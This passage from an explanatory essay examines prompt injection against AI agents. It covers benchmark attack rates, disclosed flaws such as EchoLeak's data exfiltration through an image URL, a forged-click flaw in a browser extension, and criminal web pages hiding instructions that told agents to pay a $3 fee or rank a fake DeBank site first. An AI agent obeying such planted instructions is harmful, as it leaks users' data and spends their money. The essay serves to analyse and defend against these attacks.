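Developers choose their own scenarios, attackers and numbers of attempts, so readers can't use their figures to rank models from different companies. *FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, gives 22 models the same tests. PromptArmor took professional tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and added attacks based on methods its researchers had found elsewhere. The attackers' goals included stealing data, running ransomware and making unauthorised changes to systems.

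PromptArmor ran every model at medium reasoning effort, with five trials of each case. The table shows some of the results with their 95% margins of error.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% ± 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% ± 7.1 |
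| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

The margins for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 overlap, so the test doesn't show which is more resistant. The drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is much larger than the margins and supports OpenAI's claim of a significant improvement. PromptArmor's list doesn't include Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Newer models aren't always safer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, did worse than Kimi K3. Upgrading an agent to a more capable model could therefore make it easier to hijack.

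PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable, and it built the test to include attacks that work on leading models, so the attack success rates are probably higher than a careless attacker would achieve. The test measured models' responses to PromptArmor's own scenarios, so it doesn't show how much a finished product's confirmation prompts and restricted modes would help.

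Other outside tests measure different things. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives attack success rates of 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt against 24 models in a public contest held in November 2026. But Gray Swan uses its contests to collect jailbreaks as well as prompt injections, so these figures don't isolate the risk from untrusted text. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a large public competition to study indirect injection specifically. Their co-authors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes, so the distinction between developers' tests and independent ones isn't always clear.

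### Disclosed flaws and their fixes

EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2025, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that searches a user's email and files. The victim didn't have to open the attacker's email or click on anything in it. The attack worked roughly like this:

1. The attacker sent an email containing instructions for Copilot.
2. The user later asked Copilot about a related subject, and it retrieved the email along with genuine documents.
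3. The model followed the instructions and put private data into the web address of an image.
4. The user's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the address, and the data inside it, to the attacker.

Microsoft said EchoLeak hadn't affected any customers, and it fixed the flaw on its own servers, so they had nothing to install. The provider of an online agent can update every user's agent at once, whereas the Bell System needed years to convert its offices. This is probably agent developers' biggest practical advantage over the telephone companies.

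The last step of EchoLeak, loading an image from an address the model had written, was the easiest to block with conventional software. Blocking it keeps the data from leaving even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

OpenAI's fix for Atlas relied more on the model. According to ITPro, OpenAI updated the browser after an internal team posing as attackers found weaknesses. It installed a model trained against such attacks, changed the surrounding safeguards and set up a "rapid response loop" to find and fix further weaknesses. If OpenAI responds fast enough, attackers could have less time to use an attack that the retraining missed.

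In July 2026, Manifold Security disclosed a different kind of flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the extension waited for a click before running any of nine built-in tasks, but never checked that the click came from the user. Another installed extension could forge the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking", because Claude would then read the data silently.

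The forged click resembles a false SS7 message more than an injected sentence, because it arrived through the channel meant for the user's commands and the receiver didn't verify who had sent it. The fix is simple, since browsers already let a program check whether a click came from a person or a script. Training the model would not help, because it had followed instructions from its own software.

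A fourth disclosure shows the limits of inspecting text before it reaches a model. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes disguised instructions that led xAI's assistant Grok to leak users' full chat histories without the users clicking anything. The instructions became readable only after Grok processed them with its own tools, so a filter on incoming text would have let them through.

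### Attacks in the wild

All four disclosures came from people looking for flaws, including OpenAI's own staff. Criminals are also trying prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In both, the attackers pushed their websites up the search results and hid instructions in parts of the page that people don't see.

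The first website imitated the documentation for a Python software library. It told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, then explained how to send the money to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The site was also meant to cheat human developers. The second impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the authoritative DeBank site and rank it first.

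Zscaler then sent its own agent to the sites, using 26 different models. The agent made the fraudulent payment when running on four of them, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the fake DeBank site to be legitimate when they had no trusted reference, but no model made that mistake when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison.

This is good evidence that criminals have put hostile text where agents will find it. It doesn't establish that anyone lost money, because the agents that paid were Zscaler's, running in a sandbox. Safeguards outside the model would have made both campaigns less likely to succeed. A request to fix some code gives no reason to plan a payment, and under CaMeL the documentation page couldn't have added one to the plan.

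Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that by August 2026 criminals were developing tools specifically for indirect injection. This suggests they expect to make money from it, but doesn't show that the tools work.

Cross cites an IBM estimate that breaches caused by prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million each. This figure is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how many breaches there were, and companies are more likely to notice and investigate expensive ones. Small thefts like the $3 licence fee may never be counted.

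More attacks are being documented, but few resulting losses have been reported publicly. Agents may be resisting most attacks, or attackers may still find it easier to steal passwords by email. Victims may also not realise that an agent caused their loss, since a hijacked agent acts through the user's own account.

### What developers say about a full solution

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams and social engineering, the manipulation of people into helping an attacker. It took the comparison further in March 2026. Lang (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that OpenAI now thinks about these attacks much as a company thinks about someone deceiving its employees. Lang also reports that sophisticated attempts succeeded about half the time before other countermeasures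 came into play.

Comparing agents with employees is sensible up to a point. Companies don't expect every employee to see through every scam, so they require a second signature on large payments and limit who can open which files. These controls work for agents too. But an attack that works on a popular model may work on everyone who uses it, so it can spread further than one deceived employee's mistake.

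Schneier was harsher in August 2025, writing that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" and that most developers seemed to be pretending the problem wasn't there (quoted in Willison, 2025). His criticism of developers looks unfair now that OpenAI and Anthropic publish attack rates and describe their safeguards. His claim about security still holds for the models in PromptArmor's test, since some attacks succeeded against every one of them.

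Even so, a low enough rate may be acceptable for some work. The expected loss per task is

chance of meeting an attack × chance that it succeeds × cost if it does

Suppose an agent encounters an attack in one task in 10,000, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $1,000. The expected loss is half a cent per task, which most businesses would pay for a useful assistant. The telephone companies made a similar tradeoff for years, when fraud cost them only a tiny share of their long-distance revenue.

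If a successful attack costs $1 million instead, the same rates give an expected loss of $5 per task. That might rule out an agent that handles company payments but not one that summarises public web pages. Some harms, such as publishing a journalist's sources, don't fit into this calculation.

The weakest part of this argument is the first number in the formula, because nobody knows how often agents meet attacks, and the frequency depends on how profitable attacks are. An email sent to a million inboxes would hijack a thousand agents if every agent read it and 0.1% obeyed. Success at that scale would attract more attackers, so a success rate that is tolerable while injection is rare might not stay tolerable. Users would also bear most of the losses, as PBX owners did when they had to pay for calls made by thieves, so developers have less incentive to reduce those losses.

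### Deployed agents under the yardstick

The first condition for retiring an in-band instruction channel is that the receiver no longer acts on instructions in content. Commercial agents don't meet it, since their models still obey some injected instructions and their safeguards let some of the resulting actions through. Individual attack routes can be closed completely. For example, an agent that can browse only stored pages can't send data to an attacker's site by visiting it, whatever the model has read, but it may still give its user a false answer.

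The second condition, that this holds for nearly all equipment in use, is further from being met. Attack success in PromptArmor's test ranged from 2.4% to 91.4%, and some of the models tested were open-weight. A developer can update its own service overnight, but it can't update copies of a model that other people have downloaded, and those copies can stay in use for as long as someone wants to run them.

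The third condition is that no feature brings the channel back, and agents fail it largely because of convenience. The "Act without asking" setting removes a check that might have caught an attack, and people turn such settings on because confirmation prompts interrupt their work. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is stricter, but users must choose to turn it on. Office's macro block became effective when Microsoft made it the default, so that it applied even to people who had never heard of it. The strongest restrictions on agents are not yet on by default.
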